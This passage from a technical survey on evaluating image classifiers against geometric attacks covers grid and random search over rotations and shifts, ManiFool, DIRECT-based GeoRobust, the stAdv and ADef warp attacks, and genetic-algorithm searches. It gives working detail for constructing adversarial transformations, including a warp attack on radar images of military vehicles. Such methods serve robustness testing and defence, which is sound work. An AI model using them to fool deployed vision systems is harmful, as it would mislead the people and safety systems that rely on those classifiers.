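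Rotation and shift also do more damage together than separate tests of each would suggest. On MNIST, the 25 shifts without rotation left 90 percent of digits correct, and the 31 angles without shifts left 71 percent. Even if no digit was misclassified in both tests, they would account for only about 38 of the 73 percentage points of accuracy lost on the full grid, so at least a third of all the digits were misclassified only when rotation and shift were combined. The combination mattered less on ImageNet, where shifts alone left 60 percent of images correct, rotations alone left 45 percent, and both together left 31 percent.

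Some of the errors on the small pictures may come from interpolation, since a shift of 1.5 pixels blurs the image. The ImageNet shifts of 12 and 24 pixels don't cause this blur, but nearly every rotation does.

### Checks on cropping and on noise training

Engstrom and colleagues padded some pictures with a black margin to rule out cropping, and grid search still cut accuracy on them from 92 to 7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 74 to 15 percent on ImageNet. The 15 percent on ImageNet is about half the 31 percent from the ordinary test, and it isn't obvious why. The two figures come from separately trained models, so the difference may have little to do with the margin.

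They also tested models trained to withstand pixel noise within an L∞ limit, and found little or no benefit. On MNIST, the grid search cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 99 percent to 1 percent, compared with 26 percent for the ordinary network under the same search. On CIFAR-10, the noise-trained network had a lower clean accuracy, 80 percent, and its accuracy under the grid search was 6 percent, compared with 3 percent for the ordinary network. When they applied noise and transformations together, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

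### Why the gradient gets stuck

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual pictures against rotation angle and sideways shift. The surfaces had many separate peaks, most of them too low to cause an error. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fooled the ImageNet model formed scattered bands, with correctly classified angles in between.

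A made-up example with one parameter shows the effect. Suppose there are two classes, so that a loss above 0.69 means an error, and the loss varies with the angle like this:

| Angle | 0° | 2° | 4° | 6° | 8° | 10° | 12° | 14° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A gradient search that starts at 2 degrees climbs to the small peak at 4 degrees and stays there. One that starts at 9 degrees doesn't move, because the slope there is zero. A grid with 2-degree steps finds both harmful angles without using the slope.

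Pixel noise is different because an attacker can change hundreds of thousands of numbers separately, so a search that can't climb in one direction can usually climb in another. Earlier studies of noise attacks also found that the peaks tend to have similar heights, so almost any of them is good enough. A search over three parameters has few other directions to try when it gets stuck, and its peaks differ greatly in height.

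The rough loss surface may not fully explain the gradient search's poor results. Climbing from a random start should raise the loss at least a little, yet on CIFAR-10 the gradient search did no better than the random start alone. Perhaps the fixed steps often overshot, or the implementation was weak. Engstrom and colleagues describe only one random start per picture. They report no test of twenty starts with ten steps each, which would take the same amount of computation and explore twenty places. The search clearly failed on an ImageNet model trained with random rotations and shifts, where it left accuracy at 66.05 percent, slightly above the 65.96 percent on unaltered pictures.

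Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) got similar results in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, where they ran a gradient search and the 775-point grid on the same models. One CIFAR-10 model kept 90 percent accuracy under the gradient search but only 70 percent under the grid. On CIFAR-100, a version with a hundred classes, the figures were 66 and 38 percent. These models had been trained on transformations found by gradient search, which may have made that attack in particular less effective, so the gap could be narrower on ordinary models.

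### How many random tries are enough

For a single picture, let p be the share of the allowed range that fools the model. One random try misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of finding at least one harmful transformation is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

To reach a 95 percent chance, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) tries, which is about 3/p when p is small.

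| Harmful share p | Chance with 10 tries | Chance with 100 tries | Chance with 775 tries | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 54% | 2,995 |

Worst-of-10 is therefore a good test for pictures that many transformations spoil, but it is likely to miss a single narrow weakness. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures had only a few harmful grid points, but a significant fraction failed on 20 percent or more of the grid. On MNIST, about a tenth of the correctly classified digits failed on that much of the grid.

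A tester can't reliably apply the formula to a whole dataset by using the average share. One random transformation left 63.4 percent of the ImageNet pictures correctly classified. If every picture had the same harmful share of 36.6 percent, ten tries would leave 0.634¹⁰, or about 1 percent, correct. Worst-of-10 left 48 percent, so some pictures must have many harmful transformations and others few or none. Average accuracy under random transformations is therefore a poor guide to the worst case, and the tester has to run the search.

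As with the sample of 300 pictures for human labelling, the formula also applies when no errors are found. If 300 random tries on one picture produce no error, we can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the possible changes to it are harmful. An attacker may still find any harmful changes that remain.

Random tries are enough when the aim is to show that a model is fragile or when harmful transformations make up at least a few percent of the range. The tester can check whether the search is large enough by repeatedly doubling the number of tries, k, and measuring robust accuracy each time. If accuracy still falls between 100 and 200 tries, some pictures have harmful transformations that the search has only begun to find.

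### When a grid becomes too large

A grid gives a firmer guarantee than random tries, but only for harmful regions of at least a certain size. The CIFAR-10 grid is certain to hit any block of harmful settings at least 2 degrees wide and 1.5 pixels across in both shift directions. The smallest such block fills 1/30 × 1/4 × 1/4 of the range, or about 0.2 percent. Random search would need 1,437 tries for a 95 percent chance of hitting it, nearly twice the grid's 775 points.

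Random tries do better than the grid when the model fails only in a narrow band of values. Suppose it fails at every shift, but only within a band of angles 1 degree wide. The grid's angles are 2 degrees apart, so the band can lie between two of them, and all 775 queries will miss it. The band fills a sixtieth of the range, so 179 random tries have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Yang and colleagues tested how much the spacing matters by comparing the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points on nine models, all trained to withstand rotations and shifts. The finer grid lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. A grid of this size is therefore a reasonable reference for two or three parameters, although its result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy.

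Each added parameter multiplies the number of grid points. Five values of horizontal scale increase the total from 775 to 3,875. Five values each of vertical scale and shear, which complete the six affine parameters, bring it to 96,875. Adding five levels each of brightness and contrast brings it to about 2.4 million.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that searching a grid of 100,000 points took 251 seconds for a single ImageNet picture on one graphics card. At that rate, searching the same grid for all 50,000 validation images would take 145 days. A 775-point grid would take about 2 seconds per picture, or 27 hours for the full set.

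The formula for the number of random tries doesn't include the number of parameters. If scale has no effect on whether the model fails, adding it to the search makes the grid five times larger but doesn't change the number of random tries needed. But some errors may require the right value of every parameter. Suppose the harmful settings fill a fifth of the range in each one. With three parameters, p is 0.8 percent, and 373 tries have a 95 percent chance of success. With six, p falls to 0.0064 percent, and the same chance requires about 46,800 tries. A grid fine enough to guarantee a hit needs six values per parameter, or 46,656 points, so it is equally impractical. It then makes sense to use the model's earlier answers to decide where to look next.

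### ManiFool

Like Manitest, the gradient method ManiFool, by Kanbak and colleagues, looks for the smallest transformation that changes the label. It first computes the gradient, with respect to the pixels, of the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's. Following that gradient directly would add noise that no rotation or shift can produce, so ManiFool projects it onto the pixel changes that a tiny transformation can make. It then applies that transformation and repeats the process until the label changes. It runs this search for each of the most likely rival classes and keeps the smallest transformation that succeeds. Each step also carries over part of the previous one, which helps the search get past small bumps in the score gap.

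Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with Manitest's grid on 1,000 MNIST digits. They scored both by geodesic distance on the same model, so a lower score means the search found a smaller harmful change. For shifts alone, ManiFool scored 1.68 and Manitest 1.54, and both took about 2.6 seconds per digit. When they added rotation and scaling, the scores were almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25, but ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per digit and Manitest took 29.5.

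This seems to contradict the poor results of the other gradient searches. The difference may be partly because ManiFool makes several attempts per picture, one for each rival class, and chooses its step length. The comparison also used only digits, whose loss surfaces have fewer local maxima. On ImageNet, Kanbak and colleagues ran ManiFool without Manitest, which would have been too slow, so nobody knows how far its results there were from the smallest harmful transformation. Engstrom and colleagues raise the same doubt. If ManiFool misses a smaller harmful change, the model looks more robust than it is.

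### DIRECT and other global searches

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", spreads its queries over the whole range and needs no gradient. Wang and colleagues built their testing tool, GeoRobust, on it. GeoRobust runs the model at the centre of the range, divides the range into boxes a third as wide, runs the model at their centres, then chooses which boxes to divide again. For each centre c, it records the margin ℓ(c), the correct class's score minus the highest rival score. The margin is negative when the model misclassifies the image.

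The choice of box depends on how fast the margin can change. If it can't change by more than K per unit of distance (K is called a Lipschitz constant), then the lowest margin possible inside a box of half-width σ is

$$\ell(c)-K\sigma.$$

Nobody knows K for a large network, so DIRECT divides every box that would have the lowest possible margin for some value of K, provided the possible improvement isn't negligible. Suppose a large box has margin 2 and half-width 1/2, and a small one has margin 0.5 and half-width 1/6. If K is 3, their lowest possible margins are 0.5 and 0, so the small box is more promising. If K is 9, they are −2.5 and −1, so the large box is more promising. DIRECT divides both, so it examines promising areas closely without neglecting the rest.

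Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random tries and grids on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 74 percent. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling of up to 10 percent. Each cell gives the queries per picture and the resulting accuracy.

| What varies | Parameters | Random tries | Grid | GeoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | 2,000; 58% | 2,000; 58% | 667; 58% |
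| Rotation, scale | 2 | 4,000; 56% | 5,000; 56% | 1,096; 54% |
| Rotation, shift | 3 | 6,000; 51% | 10,000; 49% | 1,187; 46% |
| Rotation, shift, scale | 4 | 8,000; 49% | 100,000; 46% | 1,295; 46% |

With one parameter, the guided search saves queries but finds nothing new. With four, it matches the grid's accuracy using about an eightieth of the queries. Random tries come within three points of the grid using 8 percent of its queries, which is good for a method that takes a few lines of code.

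But the accuracies aren't strictly comparable. GeoRobust counts a picture as robust only if its estimate of the lowest margin anywhere in the range is above zero, so a picture can fail even when the search found no error. In a separate run on another ResNet-50, the attack failed on 54 percent of pictures, but only 31 percent passed the stricter test. GeoRobust's lead over the grid in the middle rows may therefore come from this test rather than from finding more errors. The estimate also relies on the steepest slope the search observed, so it doesn't prove that a picture is robust.

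DIRECT can still need many more rounds as parameters are added. Wang and colleagues prove that, with n parameters, it comes within ε of the true minimum in at most on the order of (K/ε)ⁿ rounds. With four parameters, halving ε multiplies that limit by 16. In practice, the search is fast when the margin changes smoothly enough for early results to be informative.

A guided search is worth building when there are about four or more parameters, or when each query is slow or expensive. It also needs confidences or scores. If the system returns only a label, every correct answer looks the same and the search can't tell which changes bring the classifier closer to a mistake, so random tries or a grid are the better choice. Even with scores, a tester should also run random tries with the same number of queries to check that the guided search does better.

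### Results on other and newer models

The original result also holds on other networks from the same period. Yang and colleagues used the 775-point grid on a 32-layer ResNet. Its accuracy fell from 92 to 10 percent on CIFAR-10, from 70 to 5 percent on CIFAR-100, and from 95 to 19 percent on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Wang and colleagues later ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. With the limits on rotation, shift and scaling given above, the attack cut a standard vision transformer's accuracy from 81 to 41 percent. The best of the 18, a large transformer called BEiT, fell from 86 to 66 percent, and the worst, a 34-layer ResNet, fell from 64 to 11 percent. Several of the transformers did worse than a 50-layer ResNet, so newer designs were not reliably better.

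None of the works cited here repeats the 775-point grid on a classifier released in 2025 or 2026, so the figures of 3 and 31 percent aren't estimates for current models. The closest recent evidence comes from a different task, working out an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, tested a system in which a neural network locates the runway's four corners and a geometric calculation turns these into a position. They counted an error of more than 1,000 metres as a failure and compared three searches on 100 pictures.

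A gradient attack that sets its own step size did no better than random tries when only the rotation varied, and did worse when contrast varied too. GeoRobust found the most failures in both cases. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate changes in contrast, the median error under the gradient attack levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per picture. One reason may be that the test assigns a fixed error of 5,000 metres whenever the network no longer detects the runway, which makes the loss jump at that point, and the gradient doesn't point towards the jump.

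Theau and Ducoffe also report that within ten rounds GeoRobust narrows the area that could contain the worst case to less than 20 percent of the range. They describe the rest as safe, which is too strong a claim. Wang and colleagues explain that DIRECT returns to the boxes it has passed over and eventually divides all of them, so a harmful rotation may still lie outside the narrowed area.

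## Smooth warps that move each pixel separately

A rotation moves all the pixels by one rule, but stAdv, an attack that Xiao and colleagues published in 2018, gives each pixel its own small displacement. For a photograph 299 pixels square, the search must set 178,802 numbers, two for each pixel, instead of three. Grid search and random search are useless at that size, but gradients work well.

### The flow field

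The flow field assigns a pair of numbers (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) to each pixel i of the altered picture. The pair points from the pixel's own position to the place in the original picture where it gets its value:

$$(u_i, v_i) = (u_i^{adv} + \Delta u_i,\; v_i^{adv} + \Delta v_i).$$

That place usually lies between pixels, so stAdv uses the bilinear average described earlier, which in this notation is

$$x_i^{adv}=\sum_{q\in N(u_i,v_i)} x_q\,(1-|u_i-u_q|)(1-|v_i-v_q|),$$

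where N(uᵢ, vᵢ) is the set of four original pixels around the point.

Take a pixel at column 10, row 10, with a displacement of 0.4 pixels right and 0.2 down. It gets its value from the point (10.4, 10.2). Suppose it lies just left of an edge, with a light area on the left and a dark one on the right:

| Original pixel | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 10, row 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.432 |
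| Column 11, row 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.032 |
| Column 10, row 11 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Column 11, row 11 | 0.2 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.576 |

The pixel darkens from 0.9 to 0.576. Because it takes its value from a point below and to its right, the edge appears to move up and to the left. If all four original pixels had the value 0.9, the new value would also be 0.9, so small displacements have no effect in areas of uniform brightness. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near edges, and in one photograph of a bicycle, nearly 90 percent of the flow was on the bicycle.

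### The objective

stAdv looks for the flow field f that minimises

$$L_{adv}(x,f)+\tau\,L_{flow}(f).$$

The first term rewards misclassification. With g for the model's class scores on the altered picture and t for the wrong class the attacker wants, it is

$$L_{adv}=\max\big(\max_{i\neq t} g_i-g_t,\;\kappa\big).$$

Xiao and colleagues set κ to 0, so the term is positive as long as another class outscores t, and zero once t wins. The second term penalises differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels:

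$$L_{flow}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2},$$

where N(p) now means the neighbours of pixel p. In the main experiments the weight τ was 0.05.

If the example pixel moves and its four neighbours stay still, the penalty is 8 × 0.447, or 3.6, because each pair appears twice in the sum. After multiplying by τ, this adds 0.18 to the objective. Shifting the whole picture adds nothing, because all the displacements are equal. Rotating a 224-pixel picture by 3 degrees adds about 520, because the displacements of neighbouring pixels all differ slightly. A flow field can represent any rotation, but this penalty makes stAdv very unlikely to find one, so a tester still has to search rotations separately.

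The penalty also allows sharp tears. It adds up the differences without squaring them, so a displacement that rises from 0 to 1 pixel over ten columns gets the same penalty as one that jumps by 1 pixel between two columns. With squared differences, the gradual rise would get a tenth of the jump's penalty.

### Why gradients work here

Moving the example pixel's source point to the right changes the pixel's value at a rate of −0.76 per pixel moved, because that direction crosses the edge. Moving it down, along the edge, changes the value at a rate of only −0.02. Multiplying each rate by the effect of the pixel's value on the objective gives the gradient for that displacement.

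In a rotation, one angle controls all the pixels, and their effects on the loss partly cancel. Suppose a small rotation would move four pixels in ways that change the loss by +3, −2, −4 and +3. The total is zero, so the gradient doesn't show which way to rotate. With a flow field, the attacker can reverse the second and third movements and raise the loss by 12. The smoothness penalty reduces that gain, but a digit image has 1,568 displacement values and a CIFAR-10 picture has 2,048, so there are many other directions to search, as with pixel noise.

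Xiao and colleagues minimise the objective with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses earlier gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which helps it choose better steps.

### Success rates and the human study

Xiao and colleagues used stAdv to attack three ordinary MNIST networks and two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, with full access to the weights. It succeeded on at least 99.95 percent of digits, and on 98.8 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures for one network and 99.6 percent for the other. The objective penalizes uneven movement but doesn't limit how far pixels can move, so these success rates don't show how much movement was needed. They also can't be compared with Engstrom and colleagues' robust accuracies, which hold for a fixed range.

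The human study used 600 altered photographs made from a set similar to ImageNet. Participants saw an original and its altered copy side by side for two seconds, then chose the more realistic one. The 93 participants made 2,740 choices and chose the altered copy 47 percent of the time. If nobody could tell the two apart, the expected figure would be 50 percent, with a standard error of about one point, so people could probably detect the change slightly more often than chance.

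That is a good result for the attack, but the study covered only photographs. It included none of the digits or CIFAR-10 pictures used to measure the success rates. By Xiao and colleagues' measure of flow size, the displacements on digits were about 245 times as large as those on photographs. Participants also judged realism rather than the label, although a person who can barely tell two photographs apart will almost certainly give them the same label.

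### ADef

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, look for a small flow field that changes the label. Let h be a rival class's score minus the correct class's score, which is negative while the model is right. For each pixel i, the algorithm computes how fast h changes as the pixel's source point moves, and calls this pair αᵢ. If h changed at a constant rate, the smallest field that brought it to zero, measured by the sum of squared displacements, would be

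$$d_i=-\frac{h}{\sum_j|\alpha_j|^2}\,\alpha_i.$$

Suppose h is −2 and only two displacement values matter, with rates of 2 and 1. The formula gives movements of 0.8 and 0.4, so the estimated change in h is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2, which closes the gap. In a real network the rates change as the image is warped, so ADef applies the field, recomputes the rates and repeats until the label changes. It also smooths each field with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels, and rescales the result so that the estimate still closes the gap.

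Alaifari and colleagues say they were the first to report success rates for deformations on ImageNet. They counted an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. Their attack, ADef, fooled Inception-v3 on 98.9 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly, and a 101-layer ResNet on 99.8 percent, in about four rounds per picture. On average, the pixel that moved farthest in a picture moved 0.6 pixels.

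A wider filter makes the warp smoother but the attack weaker. On Inception-v3 the results were:

| Filter width (standard deviation, pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.1% | 98.9% | 95.9% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Average largest displacement (pixels) | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 1.17 |

The near-perfect success rates therefore depend partly on fine ripples rather than broad, gentle bends. The drop may overstate this dependence, because the 3-pixel limit also excludes some broad, smooth warps that barely change how a large photograph looks.

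### Limiting a warp

Even if an attacker can move pixels only a short distance, they can sometimes turn an image into almost any other. In the earlier picture of one-pixel black and white stripes, every pixel has a neighbour of the opposite colour. If each pixel may take its value from up to one pixel away, the attacker can give it any shade from black to white, and so draw any 6-by-6 greyscale picture.

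Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, therefore set two limits. No pixel may move more than δ, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in either direction. If γ is 0.25, a horizontal displacement must take at least four pixels to rise from 0 to 1, which rules out the tears that stAdv's penalty allows. Other testers can also reproduce these limits, whereas τ only sets the balance within one attack.

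Even a smooth warp can change the correct label. Some of the digits that Alaifari and colleagues altered had acquired features of the target class, such as a 4 whose top had curved towards the shape of a 9. In their MNIST attacks, the pixel that moved farthest in each image moved just over 1 pixel on average, about 4 percent of the image's width. Such small warps can also change the correct reading of small text, because its strokes may be only a pixel or two wide.

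*AutoFFS* (2026), a tool for planning facial feminisation surgery, uses this effect deliberately by smoothly deforming a scan until several classifiers assign it the target class. Surgeons presumably need the shape itself to change, so a smoothness penalty can't guarantee that a warp preserves the content.

### Models trained on pixel noise

Training on pixel noise gives little reliable protection against warps, though the published figures vary widely. Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv against networks trained on noise from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack on pixel values. stAdv fooled these networks much more often than two noise attacks, which succeeded 1 to 9 percent of the time on MNIST and 14 to 23 percent on CIFAR-10. However, their description does not make clear whether they made the warps on the noise-trained networks or on ordinary ones and then transferred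 them. An attack made directly on the defended network would normally succeed more often than a transferred one.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) attacked noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks with a version of stAdv that caps the displacement. A network trained on L2 noise classified 91 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 70 percent under L2 noise, but only 2 percent under stAdv. One trained on L∞ noise classified 6 percent correctly under stAdv. The table converts these accuracies into success rates.

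| Attack on noise-trained networks | Dataset | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| stAdv, Xiao and colleagues | MNIST | 28% to 50% |
| stAdv, Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 32% and 49% |
| ADef, Alaifari and colleagues | MNIST | 7% and 20% |
| Capped stAdv, Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 98% and 93% |

ADef's low figures may reflect its 3-pixel limit, its simpler search or the networks tested, and they come only from digits. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues' result is the best guide, because the attack clearly broke nearly everything. They cap movement at 0.05 and attribute that value to Xiao and colleagues, who used 0.05 as the penalty weight τ, not as a limit on movement. Two tests labelled "stAdv, 0.05" may therefore allow quite different warps.

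Dai and colleagues also tried to prevent the failure. While training on L2 noise, they added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores. This raised accuracy under stAdv from 2 to 48 percent, although the network had never trained on warps. In a separate experiment with half the penalty weight, accuracy was 17 percent, so the gain depends heavily on that setting. Further training on both noise and warps raised accuracy under stAdv to 65 percent but lowered accuracy under L2 noise from 70 to 59 percent. Later training can also undo the protection. In one network trained without the penalty, more training on L∞ noise alone cut accuracy under stAdv from 54.5 to 11 percent. Each test used 20 gradient steps per picture, so a longer search might find more errors.

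Blurring the picture before classification is a defence that takes less computation. Xiao and colleagues replaced each pixel of their altered pictures with the average of a 3-by-3 block, and the networks then classified 45 to 80 percent of the pictures correctly. When the researchers included the blur in the model they attacked, stAdv again succeeded almost every time.

### Warps with fewer parameters

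An attacker can also move a few control points and use a formula to calculate how the pixels between them move. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) does this for radar images of military vehicles. It places nine control points in a 3-by-3 grid, which gives 18 parameters, and uses a thin-plate spline, a formula modelled on the bending of a thin metal sheet. The central point, which lies on the vehicle, is allowed to move less than the eight in the background. The attack still uses gradients, but because a single gradient is noisy, it averages them over several warped copies and adds part of the earlier steps to each new one.

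Across eight ordinary networks, the warp succeeded on 79 percent of pictures on average, against 73 percent for PGD. On a noise-trained ResNet, the figures were 63 and 48 percent. The comparison on ordinary networks may overstate the warp's advantage. PGD fooled digit networks without noise training every time in Alaifari and colleagues' tests, so a rate of 73 percent suggests a tight noise limit or a weak search. Zhang and colleagues concede that producing such a warp in a real radar signal would be difficult.

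A warp can be smooth between control points and still bend straight lines. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that a thin-plate spline with the same 3-by-3 grid "bends straight lines and distorts object structures". The bending is easier to see in a building or a page of text than in fur or leaves.

### Attacking without gradients

stAdv and ADef both need the model's gradients. Estimating them from queries alone would take 178,802 extra queries per step on a 299-pixel photograph, one for each displacement value. The alternative is to make the warp on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. These attacks therefore suit a developer testing their own model, or an attacker who can edit the image file and has a good substitute. An ordinary camera is unlikely to produce the exact warp by accident.

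A low-dimensional warp avoids most of the query cost. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, imitate wrinkled cloth or paper by adding up waves at three sizes into a height map z(u, v). The slope of the map sets the displacements:

$$\Delta u=\gamma_u\frac{\partial z}{\partial u},\qquad \Delta v=\gamma_v\frac{\partial z}{\partial v}.$$

Here γᵤ and γᵥ set the strength of the warp in each direction. A genetic algorithm chooses only a few numbers, such as the height, frequency and fading of the waves, while the program places the wrinkles at random. The search needs the model's confidences but not its gradients.

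Hu and colleagues attacked four versions of CLIP using 300 photographs and reported that accuracy fell more than under earlier attacks that used shadows or lighting. The method also brightens and darkens the picture along the wrinkles, so moving the pixels may not cause all the errors. The researchers had the AI model GPT-4o rate how natural the results looked, which is a weaker check than asking people to label the pictures.

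## Searching with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate transformations, scores them using only the model's outputs, and builds new candidates from the better ones. The wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues uses one to choose a few warp settings. The same method can search chains of several changes, where a grid would have billions of points and there is no gradient to follow between discrete operations such as "sharpen" and "brighten". To know whether it beats random search, we have to count the queries each search used, and published comparisons often allow one search more queries than the other.

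### The procedure

A candidate is a list of steps, each with a transformation and a strength, such as "contrast × 0.7, then green + 30". Volpi and Murino use chains of three or five steps and allow repeats. Their full set has 211 options per step, which change colour, contrast or sharpness but don't move any pixels. It includes 20 strengths each for brightness, contrast, colour, sharpness, automatic contrast and solarising (inverting pixel values above a threshold), 30 each for adding a constant to the red, green or blue channel, and one conversion to grey. A chain of N steps has 211ᴺ possibilities, or about 9.4 million for three steps.

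The score, or fitness, of a chain is the model's accuracy f on a set of pictures after applying the chain to all of them, so lower is better. The search runs as follows:

1. Draw P chains at random and score them.
2. Select parents at random, giving each chain a chance proportional to 1/f.
3. Cross over each pair of parents: choose a cutting point at random and swap everything after it.
4. Mutate the children: with a small probability, replace each step with a random option.
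5. Score the children, which become the new population, and record the best chain found so far.
6. Repeat from step 2 for K generations, then return the best chain on record.

The whole run takes P(K + 1) evaluations. Each evaluation takes as many queries as there are pictures in the set.

Other versions differ mainly in which candidates survive. In the general scheme described in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), parents and children compete for places in the next population. Volpi and Murino discard all the parents, so their best chain may drop out of the population, though it stays on record. Elitism prevents this by copying the best candidate unchanged into the next generation.

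For a purely geometric attack, a candidate can be a fixed list of numbers, such as angle, two shifts and scale. Crossover swaps some of these numbers between two candidates. Mutation adds a small random amount and resets any number outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. Crossover is less reliable here because combining two successful candidates may produce an unsuccessful one. For example, if the classifier mislabels a picture at 12 degrees with a shift of 8 pixels, and also at −20 degrees with a shift of −5 pixels, it may still classify the picture correctly at 12 degrees with a shift of −5 pixels.

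### One generation by hand

Take four chains of three steps. The accuracies here are invented.

| Chain | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Accuracy | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | brightness × 0.7 | contrast × 0.8 | red + 20 | 0.60 | 19% |
| B | sharpness × 1.3 | blue − 25 | contrast × 0.6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| C | colour × 1.2 | brightness × 1.1 | green + 10 | 0.90 | 13% |
| D | green + 30 | contrast × 0.7 | brightness × 0.6 | 0.30 | 39% |

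The values of 1/f are 1.67, 2.50, 1.11 and 3.33, which add up to 8.61. Dividing each by the total gives the last column. Suppose the draws pair D with A and B with D. The algorithm cuts the first pair after step 1 and the second after step 2. With a mutation rate of 0.1, it changes 1.2 of the twelve steps on average. Suppose it replaces one step, "sharpness × 1.3", with "colour × 0.6".

| Child | Parents | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Accuracy |
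|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, then A | green + 30 | contrast × 0.8 | red + 20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | A, then D | brightness × 0.7 | contrast × 0.7 | brightness × 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 3 | B, then D | colour × 0.6 (mutated) | blue − 25 | brightness × 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | D, then B | green + 30 | contrast × 0.7 | contrast × 0.6 | 0.33 |

Child 2 replaces D as the best chain so far. It combines the darkening steps of both parents, which together leave about 42 percent of the original brightness.

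### Population size and mutation rate

With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, a tester can run a population of 10 for 99 generations or a population of 100 for 9 generations. The smaller population has more generations to improve, but it may soon fill up with near-copies of one candidate. Several short runs from different starting points reduce this risk.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, tested these settings. They evolved the inputs of an image generator, so their candidates were new pictures rather than transformed ones. They tried populations of 50, 100 and 200, between 200 and 400 generations, and mutation rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, with 30 runs per combination. A population of 50 worked best for digits and 100 for CIFAR-10. For both, the best mutation rate (0.1) and number of generations (400) were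 the highest tried, so higher values might have worked better.

Volpi and Murino use a population of 10 and a mutation rate of 0.1 throughout. Their procedure wastes some evaluations because the cutting point can fall after the last step, which makes the children copies of their parents, and most of these copies are not mutated. With three steps, at least 1/3 × 0.9³, or 24 percent, of the children are unchanged copies, and with five steps at least 12 percent are. Storing the scores of chains already tried avoids the need to evaluate them again.

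The same procedure is also poor at making small adjustments. Mutation replaces a step with a random draw from all the options, so with 190 options the chance that a given step moves to the next strength up is 0.1/190, or about 1 in 1,900. A tester can add a second kind of mutation that keeps the transformation and changes its strength slightly.

Selection by 1/f also gives better chains only a slight advantage when scores are close. If two chains leave the classifier with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.72, they are almost equally likely to be selected. Nesmachnow and Toutouh instead use tournament selection, drawing three candidates and keeping the best, so the choice depends only on how the candidates rank.

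### One transformation for all pictures, or one for each

Volpi and Murino search for the single chain of transformations that lowers accuracy most over a whole set of pictures. Most of the searches described earlier choose a separate transformation for each picture, so the results aren't comparable. Suppose one transformation fools the model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. The worst shared transformation leaves accuracy at 50 percent, while choosing separately for each picture reduces it to 0.

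The two searches can take the same number of queries. Scoring 1,010 shared chains on 10,000 pictures takes 10.1 million queries, as does scoring 1,010 separate candidates for each picture. The choice therefore depends on the tester's goal. A shared chain describes a general weakness, such as a camera setting or a kind of light that the model can't handle. To measure what an attacker could do with a particular picture, the tester needs a separate search for that picture.

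A shared chain also needs a second test on pictures that weren't used in the search. With 1,000 pictures and an accuracy near 50 percent, the sampling error is about 1.6 points. A search through thousands of chains will tend to select one that lowered accuracy on those pictures partly by chance. Volpi and Murino report accuracy on the same pictures they searched with, so their figures may be slightly too low.

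### Loss or accuracy as the fitness

Accuracy is a poor fitness measure for a single picture, because all the candidates score the same until one fools the model. Before then, the search can rank them by the loss or by the margin that GeoRobust uses.

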